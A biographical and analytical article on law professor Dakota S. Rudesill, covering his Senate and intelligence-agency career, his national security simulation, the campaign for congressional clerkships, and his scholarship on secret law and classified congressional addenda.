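# Dakota S. Rudesill: Government Career, Legal Scholarship and Public Views

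## Education and government service, 1994 to 2010

Dakota S. Rudesill is an associate professor at Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law, where he teaches and writes about national security law, legislation and government secrecy. Before he began teaching full-time in 2010, he worked for the US Senate, a federal appeals court and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Those jobs relate directly to his scholarship, much of which concerns classified law, nuclear weapons and congressional staffing.

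Most of the detail about these years comes from Rudesill himself. The fullest source is Ohio State University's *Dakota S. Rudesill*, the CV that its law school posted in September 2025. It lists a June 2025 lecture as upcoming, so he probably last revised it that spring. The March 2025 version, on the site of the university's Mershon Center for International Security Studies, differs in its lists of publications and media appearances but gives the same education and the same jobs before 2010. Two university biographies, Ohio State University's *Dakota S. Rudesill* and *Dakota S. Rudesill, B.A., J.D.*, agree with the CV on the main facts, but this adds little confirmation because faculty pages usually draw on what the professor supplies. Official listings confirm his job on a Senate committee. The other dates and duties below come from him and his employer and have not been checked against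 the records of the court, the law firm or the agencies.

### Senate staff, 1995 to 2003

Rudesill earned a bachelor's degree in foreign policy in 1994 from St. Olaf College in Northfield, Minnesota, where he captained the forensics (speech and debate) team. The next year he joined the office of Kent Conrad, a Democratic senator from North Dakota. By the university's count, he spent nine years on the Senate staff. He worked on policy and budgets rather than as a lawyer, since he did not have a law degree until 2006.

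Rudesill began as a legislative correspondent, a junior aide who drafts replies to constituents' letters. From 1996 to 2000 he was Senator Conrad's legislative assistant for national security, covering defense, intelligence and foreign affairs. A legislative assistant's work includes reading bills, briefing the senator before votes and hearings, drafting amendments and speeches, and meeting officials, lobbyists and constituents. At times from 1997, Rudesill also covered economic development, crime, drugs, gun control and transportation.

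Conrad's work on Russian nuclear weapons gives some idea of what the job could involve. In a 1998 speech, printed in the Congressional Record under *Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999*, he warned the Senate about tactical nuclear warheads, the smaller weapons built for battlefield use. By his figures, Russia still had between 7,000 and 12,000 of them and the United States had 1,600, and no treaty covered them. When his office asked, the CIA said it could not rule out that a few warheads were missing. Conrad wanted Congress to declare its concern, to press Russia to make the deep cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin had promised in 1991 and 1992, and to get more information from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. He had attached an amendment on the subject to the annual defense bill, and the Senate approved the bill's final text 96 to 2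 on the day of his speech.

According to the CV, Rudesill was Conrad's aide for this field at the time, and he gave a conference paper on the security of Russian warheads in 2004. Conrad did not mention him in the speech, but senators seldom credit their staff in debate. It is reasonable to guess that Rudesill worked on the amendment, but this evidence does not confirm it.

In 2001 he moved to the staff of the Senate Budget Committee, which Conrad came to chair that year. The committee writes the yearly budget resolution, which sets totals for federal revenue and spending and divides the spending among broad categories. The appropriations committees then decide the amount for each program. A budget analyst covers one or more categories, compares the administration's requests with the resolution, estimates their cost in later years, and prepares senators for hearings and floor debate. Rudesill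 covered defense and international affairs, numbered 050 and 150 in the federal budget. In *Russell Rumbaugh Joins Stimson as BFAD Co-Director*, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a later Conrad aide as covering the same two fields.

The official record supports his account. The Congressional Directory (2001), the government's handbook of who works where in Congress, listed him that December as the majority's analyst for "Defense and International Affairs". The October 2002 chapter, *Standing Committees of the Senate* (2002), has the same entry. On the committee's Republican side, two people split the subjects he covered alone. The sources differ slightly on his rank, with "senior budget analyst" on his CV but a place under "Analysts" in the directory, which groups "Senior Analysts" separately. His CV also lists him as Conrad's senior adviser on national security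 legislation and the committee's security manager, roles that do not appear in the directory's one-line entry.

Defense spending was in dispute when Rudesill arrived. The May 2001 budget resolution set aside part of the surplus, which the House and Senate budget chairmen could free for spending after Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld delivered his review of military strategy, according to Government Executive's *New Senate budget chair quickly makes waves* (2001). On June 27, Rumsfeld asked for another $18.4 billion for fiscal 2002. Conrad complained that the country had been left with "a budget with no resources" for its defense and education commitments, and he called the White House budget director, Mitchell Daniels, to a hearing on July 12. In February 2002, the committee heard outside experts on the president's 2003 defense request, the first full-year request after the September 11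 attacks, according to Conrad's *Transcript of Remarks by Senate Budget Committee Chairman Kent Conrad (D-ND)* (2002). Neither source mentions Rudesill, but questions like these fell within his portfolio.

Rudesill's work as security manager involved classified information, which is material the executive branch has marked for protection because its release could damage national security. A presidential order sets three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) according to how serious the damage would be. Members of Congress have access by virtue of their office, but their staff need a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a work-related reason to see the particular document. A committee's security manager oversees the clearances and the safe handling of classified documents. These documents are important to work on defense and intelligence spending, and in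 those years even the total intelligence budget was classified.

It is not clear exactly when Rudesill left the committee. In a press release of September 24, the Senate Budget Committee (2003) announced that Conrad was hiring Jamie Morin as senior defense analyst, responsible for defense, intelligence and other national security issues, and Jim Klumpner as chief economist. The Congressional Directory (2003) still listed Rudesill in November 2003, by then on the minority staff as analyst for "International Affairs and National Security", but that entry was probably out of date, since the directory omits both new hires and keeps the previous economist. Rudesill finished a three-year law degree in 2006, so he would have started at Yale at about the time of the announcement. Morin seems to have succeeded him, although the release does not mention Rudesill. When Morin left to join the Obama administration,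 the Senate Budget Committee gave his replacement the title "defense and international affairs analyst", nearly the same wording the directory had used for Rudesill in 2001.

### Yale, private practice and a judicial clerkship, 2003 to 2008

At Yale Law School, Rudesill was executive editor of the *Yale Journal of International Law* and student director of a legal clinic on balancing civil liberty and national security after September 11. According to his CV, he earned Honors, Yale's top grade, in 14 of 18 graded courses. He helped run crisis simulations at Yale in 2005 and 2006. In January and February 2006, soon after the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was intercepting communications without warrants, he wrote two short pieces on domestic surveillance, one of them for the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2007, the *Yale Journal of International Law* published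 his student note on precision weapons.

He spent little of his career in private practice. He spent part of the summer of 2005 in the New York office of Covington & Burling, a large law firm, and was an associate in its Washington office in 2006 and 2007. His CV lists no clients or cases.

In 2007 he was a visiting fellow in the International Security Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He worked on nuclear policy, defense strategy and national security law, published articles and organized a conference. From 2003 to 2008 he also belonged to the Project on Nuclear Issues, which aimed to train a new generation of nuclear experts. His CV describes him as a founding member.

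Later in 2007 he became law clerk to James B. Loken, then chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit. The court hears federal appeals from seven states in the middle of the country, including Conrad's North Dakota, and only the Supreme Court can overturn its decisions. Judicial clerks research and draft for a judge, usually for a year or two after law school. In an appeals court, the clerk reads the parties' written arguments and the trial record, checks the precedents, and writes the judge a memorandum on the case before oral argument. After the judges vote, the clerk often writes the first draft of the opinion, which the judge revises and is responsible for.

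According to his CV, Rudesill produced 17 opinions and more than 40 orders during his clerkship. Outsiders cannot confirm these figures from the published decisions, because opinions carry the judge's name and clerks owe the judge confidentiality. The numbers are plausible for a year's work, but they do not show how much of his wording reached the final versions. The clerkship was his first legal job in government, about twelve years after he started working in the Senate. In autumn 2008 he published his first proposal for a similar position in Congress.

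In 2008, the Council on Foreign Relations also selected him for its International Affairs Fellowship. The CV lists the selection but does not give a fellowship year.

### The transition and ODNI, 2008 to 2010

After the November 2008 presidential election, Rudesill joined the Obama-Biden transition team as Intelligence Team Confirmation Advisor. He advised Dennis Blair, a retired admiral whom Obama had nominated as director of national intelligence, and Leon Panetta, a former White House chief of staff nominated to run the CIA.

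Both posts require Senate confirmation. Nominees disclose their finances, arrange to avoid conflicts of interest, answer written questions and testify before the Senate Intelligence Committee, which votes before the full Senate does. According to the CV, Rudesill advised Blair, Panetta and the transition's intelligence team on ethics, security clearances and other intelligence issues. He was well suited to the assignment because he had recently qualified as a lawyer and had spent years working for the Senate. The CV and the biographies don't include the advice he gave either man. The Senate confirmed Blair in January 2009 and Panetta in February.

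Rudesill then went to work for Blair at ODNI as a special assistant, advising the director and the leaders of the branch that dealt with plans, policy and requirements. Congress created the office in 2004, after the inquiry into the September 11 attacks found that the intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew. The director is the president's principal intelligence adviser and oversees the combined budget and priorities of the agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. The agencies still run their own operations, and most of them belong to cabinet departments, so much of ODNI's work is getting them to agree.

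He also represented ODNI on the Detention Policy Task Force at the Department of Justice. Obama created the task force by Executive Order 13493 on January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, to identify the government's lawful options for the capture, detention, trial, transfer or release of people in armed conflicts and counterterrorism operations. The attorney general and the secretary of defense led it. A separate review, under another order of the same day, examined the cases of the men then held at Guantánamo Bay one by one. The task force considered general policy, including when to use civilian courts or military commissions and whether the government could keep holding someone it did not intend to try. It made recommendations, but the president and his cabinet made the decisions. The intelligence agencies also had an interest in its work because they supplied much of the information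 about detainees, and a public trial might expose that information.

The task force's existence, mandate and preliminary report of July 2009 are public. The report dealt largely with the choice between civilian courts and military commissions. Rudesill's CV and two biographies show only that he took part for ODNI. He served "on" the task force according to the law school biography, but "represented" ODNI according to the CV and the longer biography. "Represented" is more exact because the executive order made the director of national intelligence the member, and Rudesill attended on the agency's behalf. None of the three sources gives the dates of his service, the papers he drafted or the positions he argued for, so they provide no basis for crediting him with any particular recommendation or for assuming that the task force's work reflected his later views on presidential power.

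## Teaching at Georgetown and Ohio State, and the case for congressional clerkships

Rudesill taught part-time as a visiting professor at Georgetown University Law Center in spring 2010, then full-time as a visiting associate professor from later that year until 2013. He directed the Federal Legislation and Administrative Clinic, where students do supervised legal work on bills and agency rules. He may have started on a temporary basis, since the congressional lawyer Michael Stern called him the clinic's interim director in *A Congressional Clerkship Program* (Point of Order, 2011).

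Ohio State's Moritz College of Law hired Rudesill as an assistant professor in 2013 and made him an associate professor with tenure in 2020. He still held that rank in autumn 2025, according to the Mershon Center's *The 2025 National Security Simulation* (2025). His CV lists eight courses but does not separate current from past ones. His Moritz profile lists five: national security law and process, secrecy and surveillance, legislation and regulation, the legislation clinic, and professional responsibility (legal ethics).

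Most American law schools teach mainly from court decisions, but Moritz requires a first-year course in legislation. Rudesill, Walker and Tokaji (2015), who all taught the course, wrote that roughly half of it covers interpreting statutes. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, the rest of the program includes a clinic at the state legislature, a chance to lobby on a federal bill, and legislative work in the National Security Simulation.

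Rudesill was a senior faculty fellow at the Mershon Center from 2019 to 2023 and co-led its research cluster on security and governance from 2019 to 2022. He has been a research associate there since 2023. His CV also dates his title of simulation director at the center from 2023, although he has run the simulation since he founded it in 2013.

Between 2016 and 2020, Rudesill rose from treasurer to chair of the national security section of the Association of American Law Schools. He joined the editorial board of the *Journal of National Security Law and Policy* in 2016 and an American Bar Association advisory committee on national security law in 2023. In 2019, the Intelligence and National Security Alliance gave him its Sidney D. Drell Academic Achievement Award.

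### The National Security Simulation

Rudesill designed the simulation to give students practice that his own education had lacked. He recalled in the Mershon Center's *National security starts at Ohio State* (2017) that as a young Senate aide he had to explain complicated issues to powerful people in two minutes, which he had never practiced. He wanted students to "make their rookie mistakes before they graduate."

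He had already worked on several similar exercises. The crisis simulation he helped run at Yale in 2005 and 2006 focused on policy. At Georgetown he worked with Laura Donohue and Alan Cohn on a simulation about law in government, which they ran in 2010, 2012 and 2013. In his clinic there, he ran a smaller one on the legislative process. The Ohio State version combines these subjects and adds journalism, state and local government, and business.

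Rudesill ran the National Security Simulation in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2017, 2021 and 2023, and for a seventh time on October 24 and 25, 2025. Moritz College of Law's *National Security Simulation* page says it now runs every other year, but the law school and Mershon profiles both describe an annual exercise for more than 130 Ohio State students. The figure of 130 may come from an older headcount. In *The Ohio State National Security Simulation*, a briefing for prospective players, Rudesill (2023) counted about 130 players among 180 participants, but those players included experienced professionals and students from other universities. More than 250 people took part in 2025.

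The professionals play most of the senior officials, and students work for them as advisers, lawyers, analysts and press secretaries. In 2016, Kent Conrad, Rudesill's former employer, played the Senate majority leader. His staff consisted of a law student as counsel, an undergraduate studying security and intelligence as adviser, and a communications student as press secretary. Peter Mansoor, a military historian and retired colonel who served under General David Petraeus in Iraq, has played the president in several runs. Journalism students report on events for an internal news site, and business students play executives at a large Ohio company, which in 2017 was Cardinal Health.

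Preparation takes months. Rudesill and a team of volunteers choose what they want to teach, then write two or three main storylines and several smaller ones. For the 2016 run, they put these into a document of more than 150 pages with hundreds of "injects," which are news stories, intelligence reports and personal visits that players receive from the organizers during the exercise.

Play starts on a Friday morning with the world as it is that day, so the players can use what they know of real law and current events. They have real powers but cannot decide the results. In the briefing's example, a student playing the defense secretary may order the Navy to Antarctica but may not announce that it arrived and succeeded. Players must also follow the government's procedures. If the Pentagon team wants a decision from the president, it works through the national security adviser, whose staff also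 hears from the other agencies.

The organizers introduce most of their scripted events early to set up the problems, then improvise more of the story in response to the players' decisions. On the second morning of the 2017 run, they simulated an earthquake in San Francisco and then a North Korean missile test, according to the Mershon Center's *Students confront calamity in national security crisis simulation* (2017). At one point, the students playing legislators failed to get a bill out of committee, which Rudesill compared to a boxer being knocked out in training. By the end, the players had avoided a nuclear war, passed a spending bill and stopped an armed insurrection.

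Other runs have also combined foreign and domestic crises. In 2021, players dealt with a ransomware attack, fighting between militias in Columbus and a confrontation between NATO and Russia in the Arctic, while Congress debated whether to repeal the 2001 authorization for the use of military force. The 2025 scenarios included a North Korean missile with an unknown payload, tension in the South China Sea, and bills on tariffs, AI regulation and the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the United States. Two early scenarios later came true, a global pandemic (simulated in 2013) and a massive Russian invasion of Ukraine (simulated in 2014). Neither was a remarkable forecast, since governments had long rehearsed for pandemics and Russia had seized Crimea earlier in 2014.

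Rudesill calls the main skill "role assumption." Students have to work out what their job requires, whom they serve, and which decisions belong to someone else. He also wants them to brief busy people quickly, work with other professions, protect confidential information and keep their integrity under pressure. For students in his national security law course, the simulation is the final exam. Other schools use it too. According to Penn State, a professor at Penn State Dickinson Law built a new course around the 2023 run and brought eight students.

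There is little published evidence of the simulation's results. The Mershon Center reported that every student who completed the 2025 survey was at least slightly satisfied, but it did not say how many had completed it. Satisfaction also doesn't show that students learned more than they would have in an ordinary course. Participants quoted in university stories are enthusiastic, and one former business student credits the simulation with helping him get a job, but a university is likely to choose favorable comments. Players must keep the details off the record, so outsiders have little else to judge it by.

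### The argument for clerkships

The simulation places law students in an imaginary Congress for two days. Rudesill was also national coordinator of the Congressional Clerkship Coalition from 2008 to 2021. The coalition wanted Congress to hire recent law graduates for a fixed term, as judges do. The campaign began in 2005, when Larry Kramer, then dean of Stanford Law School, organized a letter to Congress from the deans of 145 law schools.

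As evidence, Rudesill counted where leading lawyers had worked. In 2008 he published figures from the online biographies of federal appellate judges, including Supreme Court justices, and of professors at the 20 top-ranked law schools. In 2010 his paper *Closing the Legislative Experience Gap* added the Lawdragon 500, a list of prominent lawyers chosen partly by other lawyers' votes. He included jobs of more than three months at any level of government and generally left out each person's main current position.

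| Group | Number | Legislature | Executive branch | Courts | Private practice | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appellate judges | 266 | 14% | 72% | 79% | 89% | 44% |
| Professors at top 20 law schools | 1,407 | 5% | 28% | 46% | 53% | 75% |
| Lawdragon 500 | 500 | 4% | 27% | 23% | 23% | 18% |

Legislative experience was the rarest kind in all three groups. One top law school had 49 professors, none of whom had worked for a legislature.

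Rudesill argues that the shortage starts with hiring. Congress has no established program for new graduates, while courts, government agencies and law firms do. Ambitious graduates therefore go elsewhere, and when they become judges, partners and professors, they value the experience they have and steer younger lawyers toward it. As a result, he believes, leading lawyers know too little about how statutes are made and are too quick to take questions of public policy to court. He thinks legislation has advantages for such questions because it applies to everyone, is forward-looking, can set out both principles and details, and is made by people voters can remove. He concedes that Congress may act slowly or unwisely, or fail to act.

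He expected Congress to benefit as well. His years on the Senate staff had led him to think that aides had too little time for legal research and drafting because they also handled politics and the press, and that laws contained errors as a result. Clerks would concentrate on the legal work.

In *Introducing Congressional Clerkship*, Gluck and Rudesill (2016) gave an example of what judges might learn from a former congressional clerk. Courts often assume that a word means the same thing throughout a statute, but this assumption makes little sense for an omnibus bill, which combines many separate measures, often written by different people.

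The figures are good evidence that few elite lawyers had worked in a legislature, but weaker evidence of why. Legislatures employ far fewer lawyers than firms and agencies do, so some gap would exist even if the profession valued legislative work highly. Rudesill did not adjust for this, though he acknowledged that the biographies could leave out jobs and that Lawdragon does not identify its voters. The count also can't show whether judges with legislative experience interpret statutes better. Gluck and Rudesill cite a survey in which congressional lawyers who had taken a law school course on legislation understood the courts' assumptions better than those who hadn't. This supports teaching the subject in law school, which is cheaper than a clerkship and reaches many more people.

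### The bills and the objections

Congress came closest to creating the program early in the campaign. In September 2008, the House approved a pilot program with six clerks in each chamber. Senate party leaders tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to Rudesill, who relied on unnamed Senate contacts, one Republican blocked it. The House passed a new version in March 2009 by 381 votes to 42. Its Senate supporters included Conrad and Byron Dorgan, for whom Rudesill had once interned, but Rudesill warned that it could still fail. Overcoming one determined opponent would take 60 votes and about a week of the Senate's time, which leaders rarely spend on a minor bill. The 2009 bill did not become law.

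Rudesill's CV lists five later bills he drafted with students, and none of them became law either. Representative Dan Lungren, a California Republican, introduced the first on April 5, 2011, the same day Georgetown hosted a conference on the idea. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.151 in Other Congresses* lists no action on it after referral to the Committee on House Administration. A Senate bill followed in 2013.

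Republicans Mike Lee, John Hoeven and Ted Cruz and Democrat Patrick Leahy sponsored the December 2016 bill. It would have created 12 clerkships, divided equally between the chambers and the parties, with the same pay as judicial clerkships. The senators introduced it in the last weeks of that Congress, and it expired when that Congress ended. Four senators tried again in July 2017. JD Journal's *Senators Introduce Congressional Clerkship Program* (2017) credits the drafting to those four senators, Rudesill and four other legal academics, and does not mention students as drafters.

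Steve Stivers, a Republican congressman from Ohio, introduced the last of the five bills in April 2018, with four Democrats as cosponsors. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists it as dead after referral to the same House committee. Stivers had visited Ohio State the previous October for a speaker series, and Rudesill was running a series called Congressional Conversations at the time, so the two may have discussed the idea there.

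Very little of the recorded opposition concerned clerkships themselves. The senator who blocked the 2008 bill also held up about 100 others, because he wanted Congress to offset any spending it authorized, even before it provided the money. Most of the 42 House members who voted no in 2009 reportedly objected to more government and more spending. Rudesill replied that the Congressional Budget Office estimated the program would cost less than $1 million a year. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had made a focused case against the idea.

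He therefore answered mostly objections he expected. Judges and law firms might not want a new competitor for graduates, but he thought they would gain by hiring former congressional clerks. He answered the worry that clerks would pick up political bias by saying that the profession readily accepts lawyers who have worked in the White House. Members of Congress might fear leaks, so he proposed holding congressional clerks to the same ethics rules as judicial clerks. He accepted that a lawyer can interpret statutes well without legislative experience, but pointed out that good lawyers can also do without a judicial clerkship, and that nobody treats this as a reason to abolish judicial clerkships.

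The coalition's steering committee, which included Rudesill, acknowledged that Congress already had plenty of lawyers, according to Above the Law's *Bipartisan Legislation Introduced to Increase Job Opportunities for Law School Grads* (2017), but was concerned that Congress had no regular way to train the young lawyers most likely to become influential.

His reply to the charge of elitism fits less well with the rest of his case. He argued that the program would bring in too few Ivy League graduates to weaken Congress's connection to the public. But twelve clerks a year is only 120 in a decade, which also limits how far the program could change the profession. It might still make a difference at the top of the profession. Thirteen more appellate judges with legislative experience would have raised their share in his 2008 data from 14 to 18 percent, but that would take decades, since few people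 become judges soon after law school.

The campaign seems to have faded since Rudesill's role as coordinator ended in 2021. His 2025 CV lists no clerkship bill after 2018, although both university profiles still describe him as the coalition's leader. New lawyers can also work for the legislative branch through an honors program at the Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan research to Congress. The program is open to attorneys within five years of graduation, including those finishing judicial clerkships, but they work for the research service rather than in the offices of members or committees, where Rudesill wanted to place his clerks.

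## Secret law: his proposal and its critics

In *Coming to Terms with Secret Law*, a 2015 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Rudesill examines secret law, meaning law that the public cannot read. He looks for it in all three branches of government, counts the public statutes through which Congress makes it, and proposes rules to limit it.

When the article came out, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington group that follows government secrecy, quoted his definition of secret law as legal authorities that require compliance but are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public." The definition covers a classified order telling an agency when it may point a spy satellite at American territory, but not a secret fact such as the satellite's position. It also excludes a classified memo that officials are free to ignore.

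Rudesill (2016) added in *Classified Legislation*, a summary for the legal website Lawfare, that he did not mean the term to suggest "anything nefarious." He respected the people who write these documents and accepted that they had real security reasons for doing so.

### The executive branch and the courts

Most complaints about secret law concern presidential orders, Justice Department memoranda and decisions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Rudesill found these complaints generally credible.

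The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows, and agencies treat its opinions as binding. In a 2002 memo, it interpreted the federal ban on torture narrowly, and the CIA relied on the office's advice when interrogating prisoners. Although the ban was public, the office's interpretation stayed secret until the memo leaked in 2004.

The surveillance court hears government requests in closed session. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and in 2006 the court accepted that this covered telephone records in bulk, including those of people not suspected of anything. Americans learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor.

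Donesa (2014), in *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?*, disputed that the telephone program had run on secret law, and Rudesill answered him in the 2015 article. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the executive branch gave the intelligence committees a classified description of the program for other members to read, although in 2011 the House committee did not pass it on to the whole House. This is a fair reply to the claim that the executive branch hid the program from Congress, but it doesn't take the program outside Rudesill's definition of secret law, which depends on what the public can read.

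### Classified addenda

Rudesill's main contribution to the debate was showing that Congress also makes secret law. It does so through classified addenda to the committee reports on three annual acts: the Intelligence Authorization Act, the National Defense Authorization Act and the Department of Defense Appropriations Act.

Rudesill wrote that, apart from a brief experiment with secret statutes around the War of 1812, Congress had long relied on public statutes in general terms and confidential letters in which its committees told agencies what the money was for. In the 1970s, two congressional investigations, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and many people concluded that Congress had trusted them too much. The settlement that followed included classified addenda, which let Congress give detailed instructions about secret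 programs and make some of those instructions binding.

The yearly intelligence act shows how a public statute can do this. Suppose the intelligence committees want to authorize $300 million for a secret satellite. Their staff enter the amount in a table called the classified Schedule of Authorizations, which members of Congress can read in a secure room. The bill does not mention the satellite, but section 102 provides that the authorized funding and personnel levels "are those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations."

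Both chambers then pass the bill and the president signs it, as the Constitution requires for any statute. The table does not go through those steps on its own, but the sentence in section 102 that gives it legal force does. An official who then wants to spend $350 million on the satellite has a legal problem, because the National Security Act, with some exceptions, lets an agency spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. The authorized amount is in the Schedule, so readers of the public act can see that a limit exists, but not what it applies to or how much it allows.

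The addenda also contain explanations and instructions, whose legal status is less clear. The intelligence community's top lawyer agreed with Rudesill that the Schedule has the force of law. Yet ODNI also maintained that the classified annexes to intelligence bills are not secret law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI*. The two positions are compatible if only the Schedule binds and the rest of an annex is guidance. A staff member quoted in the same piece thought the point hardly mattered, because the executive branch follows the annexes anyway, making them "binding in practical terms." It would matter in a dispute, however, because an agency that ignored part of an annex would anger a committee with power over its budget but would break the law only if that part were legally binding.

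### The count

Although Rudesill had been the security manager of a Senate committee, he based his count on the public record. He searched 36 years of statutes and committee reports, up to January 2015, for references to classified addenda. He then picked out the statutory provisions that could "reasonably" be read as giving an addendum legal force.

He found 124 such provisions in 68 public laws. About half incorporated all or part of an addendum into the statute. Others capped spending or staff, or attached conditions to a particular program. At the height of the Iraq war, for example, one provision set aside $4.8 billion for classified programs described in an annex. In the defense appropriations act for 2004, Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project, and provided for a new counterterrorism program to follow it, which was described in the classified annex.

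Congress also produced at least 271 reports with classified addenda from 1977 on. Six presidents and 37 congressional majorities of both parties took part. Rudesill wrote in 2016 that no addendum had ever been published, even with parts blacked out, and that the public did not know how long any of them was. He also noted that few members go to the secure room to read them, so most vote for provisions that give legal force to documents they have not seen.

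Rudesill emphasized that the practice was growing. Congress passed more of these provisions in the four years from 2011 to 2015 than in the first 16 years of the practice, even though it was passing fewer laws overall. This is good evidence that Congress refers to addenda more often, but not that the amount of secret law has grown. From 1991 to 2002, the defense authorization acts incorporated their entire addenda, while later acts have mostly given force to budget levels. Each provision counts once, however much of an addendum it covers, so the number of provisions could rise while the share of each addendum with legal force fell. Publishing the length of each addendum and how much of it is binding would show whether the amount of secret law has grown, and would reveal little about any program.

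### Ban it, keep it or regulate it

Rudesill considered whether the country should end secret law, carry on as before, or allow some of it under consistent rules. He set out rules for the third option.

The best argument against a ban is that it might leave Congress with less control. For some programs, publishing the law would reveal the secret. A public statute limiting the CIA to a certain number of drones at a certain base, for example, would disclose the drones and the base. If Congress could not write the limit in a classified document, it would probably not write it in public. It would go back to general statutes and private letters, which it had given up after the abuses of the 1970s, and the executive branch would decide more for itself. Rudesill saw no obvious alternative to the addenda. He wrote that they do not leak, and he credited them with letting Congress use its power over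 spending even on the most sensitive programs.

This argument works well for budgets and for instructions about particular operations, but it is much weaker for general interpretations of public statutes. The government could have told the public, without naming a suspect or a telephone company, that it read "relevant" to include telephone records in bulk. Officials might answer that terrorists would then have changed how they communicated, but that reasoning would justify hiding almost any surveillance law.

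Secrecy can also outlast the need for it. Officials used to argue that publishing even the total intelligence budget would help enemies. A 2007 law required the government to publish the main total each year, and no serious harm is known to have resulted.

The argument for keeping the current system is that it already has checks, since several committees, both chambers and the president all handle the annual acts. Rudesill credited Congress with this and with announcing its secret law in public statutes. But those checks apply only to Congress's own work, and a Justice Department opinion may go from its author to the agency that requested it without anyone outside the executive branch knowing it exists.

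### His rules

Rudesill's first rule is that public law is supreme, so a public statute overrides any secret authority that conflicts with it. He adds that secret law should not give the government more power than people would expect from reading the public law. The surveillance court's reading of section 215 would almost certainly have failed this test. Other cases would be harder, because lawyers disagree about what public statutes mean, and someone with access to the secret document would have to decide how an ordinary reader would have understood the public law.

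He called the second rule the Anti-Kafka Principle, after the novelist whose character Josef K. is arrested without learning the charge. It forbids secret criminal law and any other secret law that imposes duties on the public, since people cannot obey a rule they cannot know. But the principle does not cover secret law that harms people without requiring anything of them. For example, officials can use secret watch-list criteria to keep a traveler off a flight even though the traveler has broken no rule and has no new duty.

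Under the third rule, the Shallow Secrecy Principle, the public should at least know that a secret law exists. The government would announce each new one through what Rudesill calls a "bell ringer" and explain its legal basis as fully as it could without revealing classified facts. In a 2016 brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he suggested that the Justice Department post a notice whenever it issued a secret opinion, so that citizens could ask Congress to review it.

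His fourth rule is meant to stop secret law from continuing out of habit. Each secret law would expire or become public by a set date unless officials chose to renew it, and the brief suggested about four years. At the very least, he wanted every new administration to decide whether to keep the secret law it inherited. Most of the budget figures in the addenda apply to a single year, so an expiry date would matter less for them than a declassification date. An expiry date would matter more for presidential orders and legal opinions, which can remain in force for decades.

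The last rule requires what he called plurality of review. Each branch would check its own secret law, no agency or branch would be the only one to know of a law, and Congress would have access to all of it. Without that access, Congress might pass a statute without knowing how the executive branch or a court had secretly interpreted the previous one.

When he applied these rules to Congress in 2016, the addenda did well on notice and review but badly on the fourth rule, since the statutes behind them did not require expiry dates or declassification reviews. He also wanted Congress to assure the public that no addendum created a crime, imposed a duty on citizens or expanded the government's power beyond what the public law suggested.

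All five rules depend largely on the institutions they are meant to restrain. An agency that hid a legal opinion could also fail to post the notice, and the public could not tell.

### Hafetz and Manes

The law professor Jonathan Hafetz discussed Rudesill's argument in *Secret Law, Targeting, and the Problem of Standards* (2016), published on Just Security, an online forum on national security law. He found Rudesill's account of secret law persuasive but thought it did not fully explain lethal drone strikes, one of the most cited examples. The government's basic legal position on strikes had been public since 2010, when Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, described it in a speech. The government said it was at war with al-Qaeda and associated forces, that Congress had authorized force against them in 2001, and that strikes had to follow the law of armed conflict. In 2013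 it added that strikes outside areas of active hostilities were allowed only if capture was infeasible and there was near certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

Hafetz thought these standards were too general. The public could read that civilians must be safe, but could not tell whom the government counted as a civilian or how it weighed the risk in a given strike. Notice of another general document would not have helped much. He wanted courts to apply the standards to actual cases, especially in civil suits brought after a strike. Judges had done something similar when prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenged their detention, producing more precise rules about whom the government could hold. But lower courts had dismissed the suits over drone strikes without deciding whether the strikes were lawful.

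Hafetz offered this as an addition to Rudesill's measures, so the two disagree mostly about what the problem is. Outsiders could not check whether officials had to follow unpublished definitions of "civilian". If they did, those definitions were secret law and Rudesill's rules would apply to them. If officials used their judgment each time, there was no hidden rule to publish, and Hafetz had the better explanation. There was some evidence for each view. In August 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the government released a redacted text of its 2013 strike policy, which the public had known only from a summary. The release showed that officials had been required to follow a longer unpublished document, but it did not show how they had applied it to particular strikes, which was the information Hafetz wanted.

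Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, published in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, takes an approach closer to Rudesill's. He thanks Rudesill and Koh for comments on earlier versions and, like Rudesill, proposes a statute to limit secret law. The main difference is that Manes gives courts a larger role. He wants them to apply a "clear statement" rule based on the Constitution. Under such a rule, a judge does not read a statute as permitting something constitutionally doubtful, here the making of secret law, unless Congress has plainly said so.

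In practice, the Schedule of Authorizations would probably survive, because section 102 refers to it openly. A secret interpretation of a vague phrase, such as the one behind the telephone program, would be much less likely to survive. Rudesill's rules would require notice and review of such an interpretation, and his first rule might forbid it, but none of his rules relies on a judge to strike it down.

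Courts have weaknesses too. A court secretly approved the telephone program, and people usually cannot sue over a secret law unless they can show that it affected them. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A clear statement rule would therefore work best alongside Rudesill's public notices, and probably also a law making it easier to sue. The case for Manes's rule would be weaker if the political branches published notices and dropped old secret laws without pressure from judges, but their record so far gives little reason to expect that.

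### Developments since 2018

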